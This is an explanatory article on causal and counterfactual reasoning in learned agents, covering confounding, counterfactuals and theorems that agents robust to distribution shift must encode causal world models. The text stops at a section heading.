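# Whether causal and counterfactual reasoning make learned agents generalise better and easier to interpret

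## Causes, counterfactuals and the two claims under test

A learned agent is a system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and receives a score for the results. It learns how to choose from data or practice instead of following hand-written rules. Examples include game-playing programs, driving software and language models that carry out tasks on a computer. Such agents often do well in the conditions they were trained in but badly when those conditions change, and the people who rely on them often cannot tell why they act as they do. Researchers in causal reinforcement learning propose to address both problems with agents that represent causes and effects, or that work out what would have happened had they acted differently. The proposal contains two separate claims. The first is that causal reasoning makes agents generalise better, meaning that they keep more of their score under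 new conditions. The second is that it makes them easier to interpret, meaning that a person can find out what determines their actions.

### How agents learn

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. In driving software, for example, the policy turns camera images into steering and braking. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to obtain more reward. Imitation learning needs no reward because it adjusts the policy to copy the recorded actions of a demonstrator, such as a human driver.

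An online learner acts in the environment and learns from the consequences, while an offline learner has only a fixed record of actions, often somebody else's. A hospital cannot let a program try out doses on patients, so the program learns to prescribe offline, from patient files.

Some agents also have a world model, a learned predictor of what follows an action. They can plan by testing actions in the model before taking one. A world model need not be a causal model. If it is learned from records of another agent's actions, it may predict outcomes well when that agent chooses an action for its own reasons, but badly when someone else takes the same action for different reasons.

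A few more terms describe how policies fail. A distribution shift is a difference between training conditions and conditions of use. A spurious correlation helps prediction in training but does not hold when conditions change. Causal confusion occurs when a policy relies on something correlated with the right action instead of on its cause. For example, a car that brakes because the cars beside it brake, and ignores the pedestrian they are braking for, will drive well in traffic but will not stop for a pedestrian on an otherwise empty road. Regret is the expected score an agent loses compared with the best possible policy.

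### Seeing, doing and imagining

Researchers usually sort causal questions into the three levels that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018).

| Level | Notation | Typical question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | P(y \| x) | How does seeing X change my belief about Y? | What does a symptom reveal about a disease? |
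| Intervention | P(y \| do(x)) | What happens to Y if I do X? | If I take aspirin, will my headache go? |
| Counterfactual | P(y_x \| x′, y′) | What if I had acted differently? | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

do(X = x) means an intervention that sets X to x from outside, regardless of what normally determines X. The expression in the last row is the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′.

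Pearl's main point is that information from a lower level does not answer questions at a higher one. A shop's records of how much toothpaste it sold at each past price do not show what would happen if it doubled the price tomorrow, because whatever caused earlier price rises may also have affected customers. An experiment would answer that question. But even an experiment cannot show how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it, because nobody can go back and withhold the drug.

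Machine learning can go beyond the bottom level. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), a recent restatement of the hierarchy, places ordinary learning from data at the level of association but gives multi-armed bandits as the example for intervention. Bandits are the simplest trial-and-error problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and observes the reward from each choice. In a similar table in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) place explanation and transparency at the counterfactual level, with the question of whether hard braking prevented the accident. On that view, the two claims rely on different levels, because choosing well in a changed environment mostly requires knowing what actions do, while explaining a particular choice requires knowing what would have happened otherwise.

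### Equations and arrows

Researchers mostly use structural causal models to compute answers at the upper two levels. *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 survey by Deng, Jiang and colleagues, defines such a model as consisting of the variables of interest, noise terms for everything the model leaves out, a probability distribution over the noise, and one equation per variable that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term. In the survey's example, eating fruit raises a sailor's intake of vitamin C, which protects against scurvy. Fruit does not appear in the equation for scurvy because it affects the disease only through the vitamin.

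A causal graph keeps the structure and drops the equations. It has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here fruit → vitamin C → scurvy. If the noise terms are independent of one another, the graph also breaks the joint probability of all the variables into one factor per variable:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | direct causes of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | direct causes of vₙ)

An intervention changes one part of the model and leaves the rest alone. To compute the effect of do(X = x), one replaces the equation for X with X = x and solves the remaining equations as before. This removes every arrow into X from the graph and the factor for X from the product.

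Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues illustrate the difference between observing and intervening with a garden sprinkler in *Causal Machine Learning* (2022). The season affects both how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and sprinkler and rain both make the pavement slippery. Someone who sees the sprinkler running learns something about the season, and therefore about the rain, while someone who turns it on learns nothing about either. But a graph with its arrows reversed, so that slipperiness causes rain, can imply exactly the same independences among the four variables, in which case the data can't be used to tell which graph is right. Common sense rules out the reversed graph here, but it may not help with less familiar variables, and Kaddour and colleagues concede that the assumptions behind causal methods often can't be tested with the available data.

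### A coach who cannot see the injuries

A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives the example of a player who shoots only when healthy and close to the goal. Observed shots from close range succeed half the time, but shots taken under orders from the same range succeed only a quarter of the time, because the player then shoots even when unhealthy. The slides for a talk on the same work, *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning*, describe a hockey coach who studies a rival team's shots, orders his own players to copy them, and wrongly blames the players for the poor results.

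A variant with milder numbers shows how a confounder can reverse a decision. Half of a team's players have injuries that the coach cannot see. Given a chance, healthy players shoot 80% of the time and score on 30% of their shots. Injured players shoot 20% of the time and score on 10%. A pass leads to a goal 23% of the time, whoever makes it.

Take 1,000 chances, 500 for each group. The healthy players take 400 shots and score 120 goals; the injured take 100 shots and score 10. The coach's records therefore show 130 goals from 500 shots, a success rate of 26%, against 23% for passes. Shooting looks better. But if the coach orders everyone to shoot, the 500 chances of the healthy players yield 150 goals and the 500 of the injured yield 50, which is 200 goals in 1,000, or 20%. An order to pass would have yielded 230. The two calculations for shooting differ only in their weights:

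P(goal | shoot) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.26

P(goal | do(shoot)) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.20

The upper line weights healthy and injured players by their shares among those who chose to shoot, while the lower line uses their shares among all players, since an order applies to everybody. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of both lines, along with a medical case in which the error is in the opposite direction. Doctors may reserve an aggressive treatment for patients they sense are gravely ill, so the treatment correlates with bad outcomes even if it helps.

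More records of the same kind would not help the coach, because they would only make the 26% estimate more precise. A coach who could see the injuries could compute the 20% from the old matches by reweighting. A coach could also estimate it by giving orders at random for a while and counting the goals, which is roughly what an online learner does.

The coach would do best to give no blanket order. Left to themselves, the players score 245 goals in 1,000 chances, more than under either order, because they act on something the coach does not know. They would score 265 if every healthy player shot and every injured player passed. A learner can therefore estimate the effect of each order correctly and still do worse than a policy that uses more information.

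### One counterfactual in three steps

The coach's problem concerned players in general. A counterfactual concerns a particular past case, and what happened in that case is part of the evidence. Suppose that a structural causal model contains the equation

outcome = 2 × action + noise

and that on one occasion the action was 1 and the outcome 5. What would the outcome have been had the action been 0?

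1. Infer the noise. Since 5 = 2 × 1 + noise, the noise on this occasion was 3.
2. Change the action to 0 and leave everything else, including the noise, as it was.
3. Predict again. The outcome would have been 2 × 0 + 3 = 3.

An interventional question about action 0 has a different answer. If the noise averages zero, setting the action to 0 on a new occasion gives an outcome of 0 on average. The counterfactual answer is 3 because the noise raised the outcome on this occasion, and the counterfactual keeps that noise the same.

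Often the evidence only narrows down the possible values of the noise, so the inference step yields a probability distribution instead of a single value. In Schulte and Poupart's version of the hockey example, a shot can succeed only if the goalkeeper is unfit, and the player cannot see whether this is so. A healthy player close to the goal passes, and a moment later the team scores. Scoring shows that the goalkeeper was unfit, so a shot would certainly have gone in. Before the team scored, the best estimate of the probability that the same shot would succeed was one half.

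All of this depends on having the right equations, which experiments do not always supply. If half the patients in a trial recover with a drug and half recover without it, the drug may do nothing for anyone, or it may cure the half who would otherwise have stayed ill and harm the half who would otherwise have recovered. Both models fit every possible result of the trial. Yet for a patient who took the drug and recovered, the first implies that the patient would have recovered without it, and the second implies that the patient would have stayed ill. According to a theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, such ambiguity is typical, because data from one level almost always leave the answers at higher levels undetermined. An agent that learns from imagined outcomes therefore relies on a model that records of real outcomes cannot fully check.

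### Why causal models are supposed to help

The argument for better generalisation is that causal relationships stay stable when the environment changes. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues describe a self-driving car trained in sunny California, which may learn to associate a blue sky with safety. That association fails in a rainier place, but the effect of the car's speed on its stopping distance does not depend on the colour of the sky. They hold that causal mechanisms remain stable across environments, and conclude that a policy that uses only causal predictors is inherently robust to distribution shift. Deng and colleagues argue more cautiously that an ordinary statistical model describes a single probability distribution, while a causal model describes one for each possible intervention. An agent with a causal model is thus potentially better prepared for some of the changes it may meet.

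The hockey team example supports this argument but also shows a gap in it. Suppose that the share of injured players rises from half to three quarters. The success rate of recorded shots falls from 26% to about 21%, and that of ordered shots, which is the causal effect, falls from 20% to 15%. The scoring rates of healthy and injured players stay at 30% and 10%, so a coach who knows these rates and the new share can work out the 15% without playing a match. But if the injuries themselves get worse, the 10% changes too, and the coach can't work out its new value from the old model. Wet roads likewise change how well brakes work. Pearl adds the necessary qualification that good performance after a change can be expected only if the change is localised and identified. Without that qualification, the claim of inherent robustness is too strong.

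The argument for interpretability is simpler. A person can read a graph whose nodes are season, sprinkler, rain and slipperiness, but not a neural network's millions of numerical weights. Bareinboim and colleagues attribute both the fragility and the opacity of present systems to the lack of an explicit language for causal mechanisms. The argument is strongest where the variables already have names. An agent that sees only camera images must first form its own variables, and an arrow between two unnamed quantities explains little. Even a readable graph describes the environment rather than the agent's policy, and if a separate neural network chooses the actions, it may leave much of the graph unused.

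Deng and colleagues themselves write that causal inference is no panacea and depends on the quality of its assumptions. Researchers also disagree about where ordinary methods need help. In *Causal Learning and Reasoning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Briglia writes that ordinary methods have been remarkably successful when agents observe everything relevant and learn from their own actions, but finds the resulting policies brittle outside those conditions. If that is right, the benefit of causal methods should vary considerably between settings.

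### What would count as evidence

The natural test of the generalisation claim compares two agents that differ only in the causal component, with the same data, the same amount of computation and networks of similar size. Both then face a shift that breaks a known correlation. If the claim is right, the agent with the causal component should lose less of its score. A high training score is not evidence for or against the claim, because a spurious correlation helps in training by definition. Information is harder to equalise, and if a designer tells only one agent which variables matter, the result may show only that hints are useful. A theorem can also count as evidence, to the extent that its assumptions fit real agents.

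Interpretability needs different measurements. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually determines the agent's behaviour, and one can test it by intervention. If an explanation attributes a car's braking to a pedestrian, the car should no longer brake when the pedestrian is removed and nothing else changes. Testing whether an explanation helps people requires experiments that measure whether they get better at predicting the agent's actions or spotting its mistakes. An explanation can pass either test and fail the other. For example, a complete list of a network's weights is faithful but useless to a human reader. People may also be satisfied by a simple explanation, such as the one about the pedestrian, even when it is false.

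Generalisation and interpretability need separate evidence. An agent might handle every shift with a network that nobody can interpret, and a graph that is easy to read might be wrong.

Results also depend on where the causal reasoning takes place. Sometimes the designer builds it in. In *Integrating Causal DAGs in Deep RL*, Xu, Maasch and Gan use a given causal graph over the observed variables to construct the agent's description of its situation. Success with this approach is evidence that the supplied knowledge is useful, but it doesn't show whether the agent could have acquired that knowledge.

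An agent may also learn a causal model without being designed to, because its task requires one. *Robust agents learn causal world models* examines this possibility, and its central theorem concerns agents that keep their regret low across many distribution shifts. Such causal knowledge could help an agent generalise without making it easier to interpret, because the knowledge may be scattered through a network's weights in a form that no person could recognise.

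Finally, the reasoning may be done by an outside observer who studies the agent as a system. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) takes this approach to agents whose inner workings are opaque, and argues that the analyst has to run experiments with systematically chosen manipulations because observation alone is not enough. A more recent example is *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, by Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2026). Such an analysis can make an agent easier to understand even if the agent does no causal reasoning.

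## Theorems that adaptable agents must have learned a causal model

Some agents adapt to many tasks and environments although nobody built causal reasoning into them. They may be exploiting other regularities that neural networks pick up easily, or they may have acquired causal knowledge in training. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind argue for the second explanation in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They prove that, under certain assumptions, if an agent always does well across a large range of changes in its environment, an observer can work out the environment's causal graph and its probabilities from the agent's responses to those changes. They conclude that the agent must have learned a causal model.

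In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a similar-sounding result, the good regulator theorem. Richens and Everitt point out that it shows only that some optimal controller chooses its action as a fixed function of the system's state, although people often take it to mean that every good controller must have a model of the system. That function may be trivial, such as always taking the same action. The newer theorem excludes such cases because it requires good performance in many altered versions of the environment, where no single response is always best.

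### Decision tasks as graphs

The proofs use causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with one node for the agent's decision and one for its score, called the utility. The other nodes are variables of the environment. Arrows into the decision show what the agent observes before choosing, and arrows into the utility show what the score depends on. In an example from the paper, a doctor decides whether to give a painkiller whose benefit depends on which of two diseases the patient has. Nobody can observe the diseases directly.

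The environment changes through local interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value. The rule may fix the value, shift it by a constant or turn yes into no. Richens and Everitt exclude rules such as "make Y depend on X", which would create a cycle if Y already caused X. The observer would need the causal graph to know whether such a rule was allowed, and the proof is supposed to recover that graph.

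The theorems also allow mixtures, which pick one of several local interventions at random. A treatment that cures a disease in 40% of patients is a mixture because it sets the disease to "absent" with probability 0.4 and otherwise leaves it alone. The agent knows which mixture is in force but gets no practice in the changed environment. A doctor is in this position when she moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment and she must prescribe well from the first day.

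### How a change of bet reveals a probability

A simple bet shows how the proof works. X is 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. The agent bets on the value of X without seeing it and wins a point if the bet is right. An observer knows the scoring rule but not the 0.3. If nothing in the setup is changed, a good agent bets on 0, so the observer learns only that the probability of X being 1 is below one half.

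The observer then interferes. With probability q a device sets X to 1, and with probability 1 − q it does nothing. The agent knows q. The probability that X is 1 becomes

P(X = 1) = q + (1 − q) × 0.3 = 0.3 + 0.7q

When q is 0 the best bet is 0, and when q is 1 the best bet is 1. In between, the best bet flips where both values are equally likely, at 0.3 + 0.7q = 0.5. That gives q = 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. The observer tries many values of q, notes where the agent changes its bet, and solves the equation for the unknown probability p:

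p = (0.5 − q) / (1 − q) = 0.214 / 0.714 = 0.3

An agent that assumed the probability was 0.4 would change its bet at about 0.17 and lose points, on average, at every setting from there to 0.29. Only an agent whose behaviour matches the true probability bets well at every setting.

The same procedure reveals causal arrows. Suppose a second hidden variable, Y, is 1 in two thirds of cases. X is 1 in 40% of the cases where Y is 1 and in 10% of those where Y is 0, so X is 1 in 30% of all cases. These figures show that X and Y are correlated, but not which way the arrow points. The observer therefore sets Y from outside and looks for the flip point again.

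| What the observer does to Y | Flip point if Y causes X | Flip point if X causes Y |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| do(Y = 0) | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| do(Y = 1) | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Records of X and Y look the same in the two cases. An agent that knew those records perfectly but had the causal direction backwards would bet as well as possible until somebody intervened on Y, and badly afterwards.

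If Y is just an effect of X, and the agent neither observes Y nor gets points for it, the bets show only that Y does not affect X. The theorem covers only variables that influence the score, whether directly or through other variables, including what the agent observes. The full proof works backwards through these variables. It recovers the probabilities of the score's direct causes, uses them to recover the causes of those causes, and so on until it has covered everything upstream.

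### Exact recovery, approximate recovery and the converse

Theorem 1 concerns agents that always choose optimally. For almost all decision tasks that meet the assumptions, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the joint probabilities of all variables upstream of the score. The agent's decisions therefore reveal how hidden variables affect one another, and an observer can answer every interventional question, the second of Pearl's levels, about the upstream variables.

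Real agents make mistakes, so Theorem 2 allows a regret of up to δ under each intervention. For small δ, the observer recovers each probability with an error that grows in proportion to δ. In the betting example, suppose the agent may lose up to 0.05 points per bet on average. It may change its bet anywhere between q = 0.25 and q = 0.32, and the observer's estimate of the 0.3 will lie between 0.26 and 0.33. Doubling the permitted loss to 0.1 roughly doubles the range, to between 0.22 and 0.36. At a permitted loss of 0.4 the guarantee is almost useless, because an agent that always bets on 1 satisfies it, and would still satisfy it if the true probability were anything above 0.3. These errors can hide weak arrows. The proof's procedure omits doubtful arrows, so the recovered graph may lack some arrows but contains no false ones.

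Conversely, Theorem 3 shows that someone who has the causal model, with all common causes included, can compute the best policy for any of these shifts and any score that depends on the modelled variables. Small errors in the model cause a proportionally small amount of regret. Together, the theorems show that an approximate causal model is both necessary and sufficient for low regret under local interventions.

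Richens and Everitt also tried the recovery procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables and a choice between two actions. One variable influenced the other, and the procedure had to identify which was the cause. It was right in about 90% of the environments, against 50% for guessing, when the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected score between the two actions. That is encouraging for agents that are far from perfect, but the agents in this simulation were not trained. The researchers computed the optimal policy for each environment and replaced it with a random choice wherever the regret limit allowed. The simulation therefore tests whether a model can be recovered from behaviour, not whether training produces such behaviour.

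The theorems also limit what an agent can learn from a fixed dataset. Such data generally don't determine which of two related variables causes the other. If low regret under shifts requires knowing this, no training method can guarantee low regret without further assumptions or data from changed conditions. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the problem of transferring learning to a new setting.

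### How much the assumptions exclude

The proof assumes that the agent's decision does not influence the environment variables that determine the score. This holds for a program that labels X-ray images, since the label does not alter the patient's bones, but fails for most tasks in reinforcement learning. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose presence in a lane changes the traffic it has to deal with. Richens and Everitt expected they could drop the assumption, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved a version without it. Their procedure extracts the causal model by querying agents that respond optimally, and they apply the result to tasks with many successive decisions and incomplete observations.

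The words "almost all" exclude little. One exception, for example, is a task where a variable changes how widely a payoff varies but not its average, so the variable never affects the best decision. Such exceptions require an exact coincidence among the task's probabilities and scores, so a task with randomly drawn values has zero probability of being one.

A much heavier requirement is that the agent must do well under every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, including variables it can't see. A car that copes with rain, darkness and unfamiliar towns has handled only a few of these shifts. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have part of the causal knowledge, but their theorems don't establish how much. They also grant that other regularities that deep learning exploits may be enough for low regret in many real tasks. The theorems are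 therefore compatible with causal methods bringing no advantage on some recorded data, and with agents learning well from their own actions without them.

Critics have also objected to the assumption that the agent knows which intervention has taken place. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, a detailed commentary on the proof, calls this unnatural because real agents learn of changes through senses that are part of the environment. One of the original paper's authors replied that adapting to an unknown change is strictly harder than adapting to a known one, so any agent that can adapt to unknown changes must also have the causal model. The reply is logically sound, but it does not show that such agents exist. In the betting example, an agent that sees nothing and does not know q cannot change its bet at the right point, however much it knows about X.

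### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem for agents that must pursue new goals in a familiar environment. The environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can reach and observe. If the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P. A goal is a sequence of instructions, such as "reach this state at some point" or "be in that state at the next step", or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may have the goal of either repairing a machine or fetching an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of instructions in its longest sequence.

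The theorem applies to an agent whose chance of success, for every goal up to depth n, is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From the policy of such an agent one can compute an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof again uses the point at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose that a push opens a sticking door with probability 0.3. A robot presses one of two buttons and then pushes the door ten times. It succeeds if it pressed the left button and at most k pushes open the door, or if it pressed the right button and more than k do. Pressing left succeeds 38% of the time if k is 2 and 65% of the time if k is 3. A capable robot therefore switches from right to left when k rises from 2 to 3, which shows that about three pushes in ten succeed. A longer series of pushes gives a finer estimate.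 The threshold k plays the role that the weight q played in the bet on X.

For a transition with probability 0.3, the error is at most 0.07 when the agent has a failure rate of 10% and goals of depth 101. A failure rate of 90% raises that limit to about 0.2, but increasing the depth to 10,001 then lowers it to 0.02. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore know its environment well if it keeps its success rate above a fixed fraction of the best possible over very long tasks. But for a transition with a probability of one in a thousand, the limit at depth 101 and a failure rate of 10% is nearly five times the probability itself, so an agent can meet the requirement and know almost nothing about unlikely accidents.

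Agents that look only one step ahead are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if every goal concerns the very next state, no method of analysis can determine anything about the size of any transition probability, even from an optimal policy. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach the goal, but not how likely that action is to succeed.

They also tried recovering models from trained agents, in a random environment with 20 fully visible states and 5 actions. Agents with more training data handled deeper goals, and the models recovered from their policies became more accurate at about the rate the theorem predicts. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error stayed low. This is better evidence about learned agents than the simulation with 1,000 environments, although the environment is still very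 small.

The recovered model contains transition probabilities, which can leave the direction of causation undetermined. In an industrial plant, for example, a pump's speed and the pressure in a pipe may change within the same time step. The speed may determine the pressure, or a controller may adjust the speed in response to the pressure. Both arrangements can produce the same transition probabilities, and an agent that knows those probabilities can plan for any goal while the plant stays as it is. But if an engineer fixes the pump's speed by hand, the pressure will respond only if the speed determines it. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals, so an agent that can achieve any goal in one environment may still fail when the environment changes.

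### Weaker demands on the agent

Several papers from 2026 relax the conditions of these theorems. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, allows agents that choose partly at random and observe only part of their environment. The proof for random policies requires a failure rate below one half, because a robot in the door example can achieve at least half of the best possible success rate by tossing a coin between the buttons, without knowing anything about the door. Below that limit, an agent that chooses partly at random must still learn about its environment. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, obtain a similar result for partly hidden environments that an observer can restart and probe repeatedly.

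*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes a limit on an agent's average regret over a specified set of tests, rather than competence at every goal. Each test is a bet on what will follow a sequence of actions. If the right bet wins 80% of the time, an agent with a regret of 5% of the best possible score on that bet can choose the wrong side in at most about 7% of cases. If the right bet wins 51% of the time, the same limit permits any behaviour. Meeting the limit therefore requires knowledge only when a bet has a clear favourite. An agent that can't see everything also needs memory, because if two histories call for opposite confident bets and the agent treats them alike, it must do badly on at least one.

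Such bets show which outcome the agent favours but not how probable it thinks that outcome is. Nayebi recovers this probability by having the agent repeatedly choose between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery, with a different known chance of winning each time. With ten different lotteries and no regret, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most 0.05.

Nayebi also works out which of Pearl's levels such theorems reach. If choosing an action amounts to an intervention, low average regret yields an approximate model of each action's effects, which belongs to the second level. Even an exact model of these effects would not determine counterfactuals because, as in the drug trial, it leaves open how the results of two actions would have been related on the same occasion. An optimal agent need not know what would have happened had it acted otherwise, so these theorems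 do not support the view that agents must reason counterfactually to generalise.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more sceptical result about imperfect agents whose choices are deterministic and depend only on the current state and the goal. For any permitted failure rate below 100%, such an agent will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. It therefore cannot meet the 2025 theorem's condition at every depth, although it may do so up to a fixed depth. The result matters less for agents with memory, since an agent that looks only at the current state can easily lose track of how much of a long goal it has completed.

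Lu and colleagues propose to certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. For a transition probability of 0.3, a failure rate of 10% and a depth of 100, their limit on the error is about 0.03, less than half the 2025 theorem's limit. But their procedure takes the true transition probability as an input and checks the agent against it. To show that an agent understands a crucial step, such as logging in to a website, the tester must already know how that step works.

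### Whether the agent uses the model

The most important published objection concerns the phrase "world model". *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* argues that the phrase suggests a part of the agent that represents the environment and that the agent consults when making decisions. The theorem establishes only that an outsider can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's behaviour. The commentary compares this with a classic theorem of decision theory, which shows how to compute a utility function from the choices of anyone with consistent preferences. Nobody infers from that theorem that such people have a utility function in their heads and maximise it. The reconstruction also uses variables that the observer chose, and the agent may divide the world into very different ones.

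A lookup table illustrates the objection. Suppose the agent that bets on X is a table of 101 rows, which lists a bet for each value of q from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The bet is 0 in the row for q = 0.28 and 1 in the row for q = 0.29. An observer can calculate from these two rows that the unknown probability lies between 0.296 and 0.306. Whoever filled in the table had to get this information from somewhere, but the agent itself does no causal reasoning.

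Richens and colleagues accept this limit, writing that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else. A table would become impossibly large in a rich environment, so it is plausible that capable agents store the information more compactly, in something closer to a model. But none of these proofs includes that argument, which is about memory and computation.

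The theorems thus support the conclusion that an agent that does well under a sufficiently wide range of shifts has the causal information, whatever its architecture or training. They do not show that adding a causal module to an agent will make it more robust. An ordinary network might acquire the same information from varied training, and a module with a wrong graph could make the agent less robust. Theorem 3 shows that an accurate model is enough to compute good policies, but it takes the model as given and does not account for the resources needed to learn it and plan with it.

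### What a recovered model offers interpretability

Richens and Everitt see a use for their result where machines outperform human understanding. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins very accurately, but a study they cite found that it had not improved scientists' understanding of how proteins fold. If an agent controls a system robustly enough, an observer could in principle extract a readable causal model of that system from the agent's decisions. The observer would not need access to the agent's internal workings, and so could also apply the method to a commercial model whose weights are secret.

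Like any causal graph of the environment, though, such a model would explain the agent only indirectly. As agents approach optimal performance, the models recovered from them all converge on the true model. The lookup table and an agent that reasons step by step would yield identical graphs, so one couldn't tell from the graph which agent it came from. The graph is faithful to what a good policy has to take into account, but not to the process that produces a particular decision.

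An agent's mistakes may be more informative. Richens and colleagues describe a variant of their theorem in which the agent acts almost optimally given its own beliefs, which may be false. The same procedure then recovers those beliefs, and an engineer could compare them with the facts to find where the agent is likely to go wrong. But this variant assumes that the agent has a world model and acts consistently with it. An agent that has accurate knowledge but plans badly may also seem more ignorant than it is. Researchers can sometimes find such knowledge in a network's internal activity, but they usually have to fit a separate decoder to each network, and it may be unclear whether the knowledge was in the network or the decoder.

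The 2024 procedure is also demanding in practice. An observer must choose the variables, know how the agent's score depends on them, and obtain its decisions under very many interventions. With a language model, the observer could describe the interventions in words. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* gives the hypothetical example of telling a model that a person's dietary habits have been set to a certain value, and inferring from its answers which causal relations it assumes between diet, blood pressure and life expectancy. The result would depend on whether the model treats such a sentence as an intervention or as more evidence about the person.

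## Theorems on when ordinary learning already finds causal effects

The theorems about adaptable agents do not settle whether a designer must add anything causal to an agent's training. An agent can often learn what its own actions do without such additions. Schulte and Poupart prove that if a learner observes everything on which the data-generating policy based its actions, the success rates in the records equal the effects of those actions. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then estimates causal effects without a causal graph.

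The data-generating policy is the one whose actions produced the records, whether it is the learner's own or someone else's. In their 2025 version, Schulte and Poupart simplify the condition to require that the learner be able to execute that policy. A hockey player can follow the rule "shoot if healthy", but the condition fails for a coach who cannot see injuries and so cannot follow the rule.

### Why it is enough to see the reasons

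Let A be the action, Y a later outcome, and X a set of observed variables that includes every direct cause of A. The central lemma is

P(y | x, do(a)) = P(y | x, a)

In the product formula for causal graphs, do(a) removes only the factor for the action, P(a | direct causes of A). The conditional probability P(y | a, x) is the joint probability of y, a and x divided by that of a and x. Since x fixes the direct causes of A, the factor for the action is the same number in every term of the numerator and denominator, so it cancels and leaves the probability that the intervention would have given, P(y | do(a), x).

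The cancellation works only if that number is not zero. If injured players never shoot, the records contain no success rate for their shots, and we cannot derive one from any lemma.

In the earlier hockey example, healthy players score on 30% of their shots and injured players on 10%, whether they choose to shoot or are ordered to. Players choose to shoot more often when healthy, which changes how many shots each group takes but not its success rate. Since 23% of passes lead to goals, the best policy available is that healthy players should shoot and injured ones should pass, and a learner who sees the injuries can find this from plain averages.

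The learner does not need to observe everything that affects the score. The goalkeeper's fitness matters for every shot, but if the players cannot see it either, it does not influence their choice and averages out in the same way for voluntary and ordered shots. Random choices are also fine, as long as the randomness affects only the action.

### Four sources of data

| Source of data | Example | Does the learner see all the reasons for the actions? | Do success rates equal causal effects? |
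|---|---|---|---|
| Online learning | A player learns from her own shots | Yes | Yes |
| Offline learning, full observation | A program studies recorded Go games | Yes | Yes |
| Offline learning, hidden information | A coach studies a rival team's matches | No | Not in general |
| Imitation of a better-informed demonstrator | A driving program learns from drone footage | No | Not in general |

An online learner acts on its own observations, so it has access to the reasons for its actions. This remains true if it sometimes explores at random or reuses experience from earlier versions of its policy, because all versions had the same inputs. If the policy relies on memory, the memory counts as an input.

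One objection is that agents may not know why they act. Schulte and Poupart discuss a gambler whose choices depend on how drunk he is. He would choose better if he treated his urge to make a risky bet as evidence of how drunk he is, and Bareinboim and colleagues develop a decision rule for such agents that takes the intended action into account. Schulte and Poupart reply that software is unlikely to have this problem, because a program's interface defines its inputs. The reply is convincing for a self-contained program, but less so if, for example, a safety driver sometimes takes the wheel and the log records the driver's actions as the software's.

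Schulte and Poupart's example of offline learning with full observation is AlphaGo, the Go program that first trained on records of masters' games. Both players see the whole board. Even so, stronger players choose better moves and also play better afterwards, so if the records mix players of different strength, the share of games won after a move may partly reflect the strength of the player who made it.

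When the records omit some of the reasons for decisions, the error carries over to sequences of decisions. In Schulte and Poupart's version of the hockey example, shots from close range succeed half the time in the records but only a quarter of the time when players are ordered to shoot. Suppose players near the goal shoot half the time, and when they don't, the team has an even chance of staying near the goal for another try. The recorded success rate then implies that one attack in three leads to a goal, but the correct figure is one in six.

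A demonstrator may likewise brake because the car ahead shows a tail light, while the drone footage shows only where the cars are. The imitator cannot copy this rule and may rely on something else. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives the example of a hidden gust of wind that affects both an expert's turns and something the imitator observes, so that the imitator mistakes what it observes for the reason to turn. An imitator that sees everything the demonstrator sees avoids this problem but can still suffer from causal confusion, because the lemma concerns the effects of actions and an imitator has to learn their causes.

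### Questions with and without hindsight

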